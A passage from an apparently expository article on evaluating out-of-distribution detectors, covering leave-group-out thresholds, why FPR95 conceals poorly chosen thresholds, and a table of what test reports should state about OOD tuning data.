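Leaving out groups is the wrong approach in the any-shift setting, where the detector is supposed to flag a new site. In other settings, it gives a more realistic false-alarm rate but raises the threshold, so the detector misses more shifts. To get a rough estimate of those misses, the exoskeleton's developer could leave out both David and jogging. The developer could then measure false alarms on David's walking and use his jogging as a stand-in for an unfamiliar movement.

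Standard tests don't reveal a badly chosen threshold, because researchers who compute FPR95 set the threshold to accept 95% of ID samples. If those are the test samples, the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction. The ankle exoskeleton's frequent false alarms outdoors showed up only because its developers had fixed the threshold in advance.

### What a test report should state

A reader who has no OOD data needs to know whether anyone used such data before the final test. "Post-hoc", "training-free" and "unsupervised" don't answer this. A few lines would, as in these examples for two of the studies above:

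| What to state | Kim and colleagues, on ImageNet | Mondal and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Real OOD data used for tuning | OpenOOD's validation pictures, from OpenImage-O | None |
| Tuning data and test data from the same collection | Yes, for one of five OOD test sets | No real OOD tuning data |
| How they chose the settings | Best of 80 combinations of two settings | Search over up to seven settings, on simulated OOD data |
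| Data that trained the network | ImageNet only | CIFAR-10 only |
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of ID samples | Not needed for AUROC |

The report should also list the other detectors and OOD test sets the researchers tried. If the threshold came from set-aside data, the report should identify the groups left out and give the false-alarm rate for each, as well as the average.

Researchers who tune a detector on real OOD data can also report its results with settings chosen from ID data alone, for readers who have no OOD data. For PLF on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD figure is 0.897 with OOD tuning and 0.868 with ID data alone, and the second is the more realistic expectation for a developer without OOD data.
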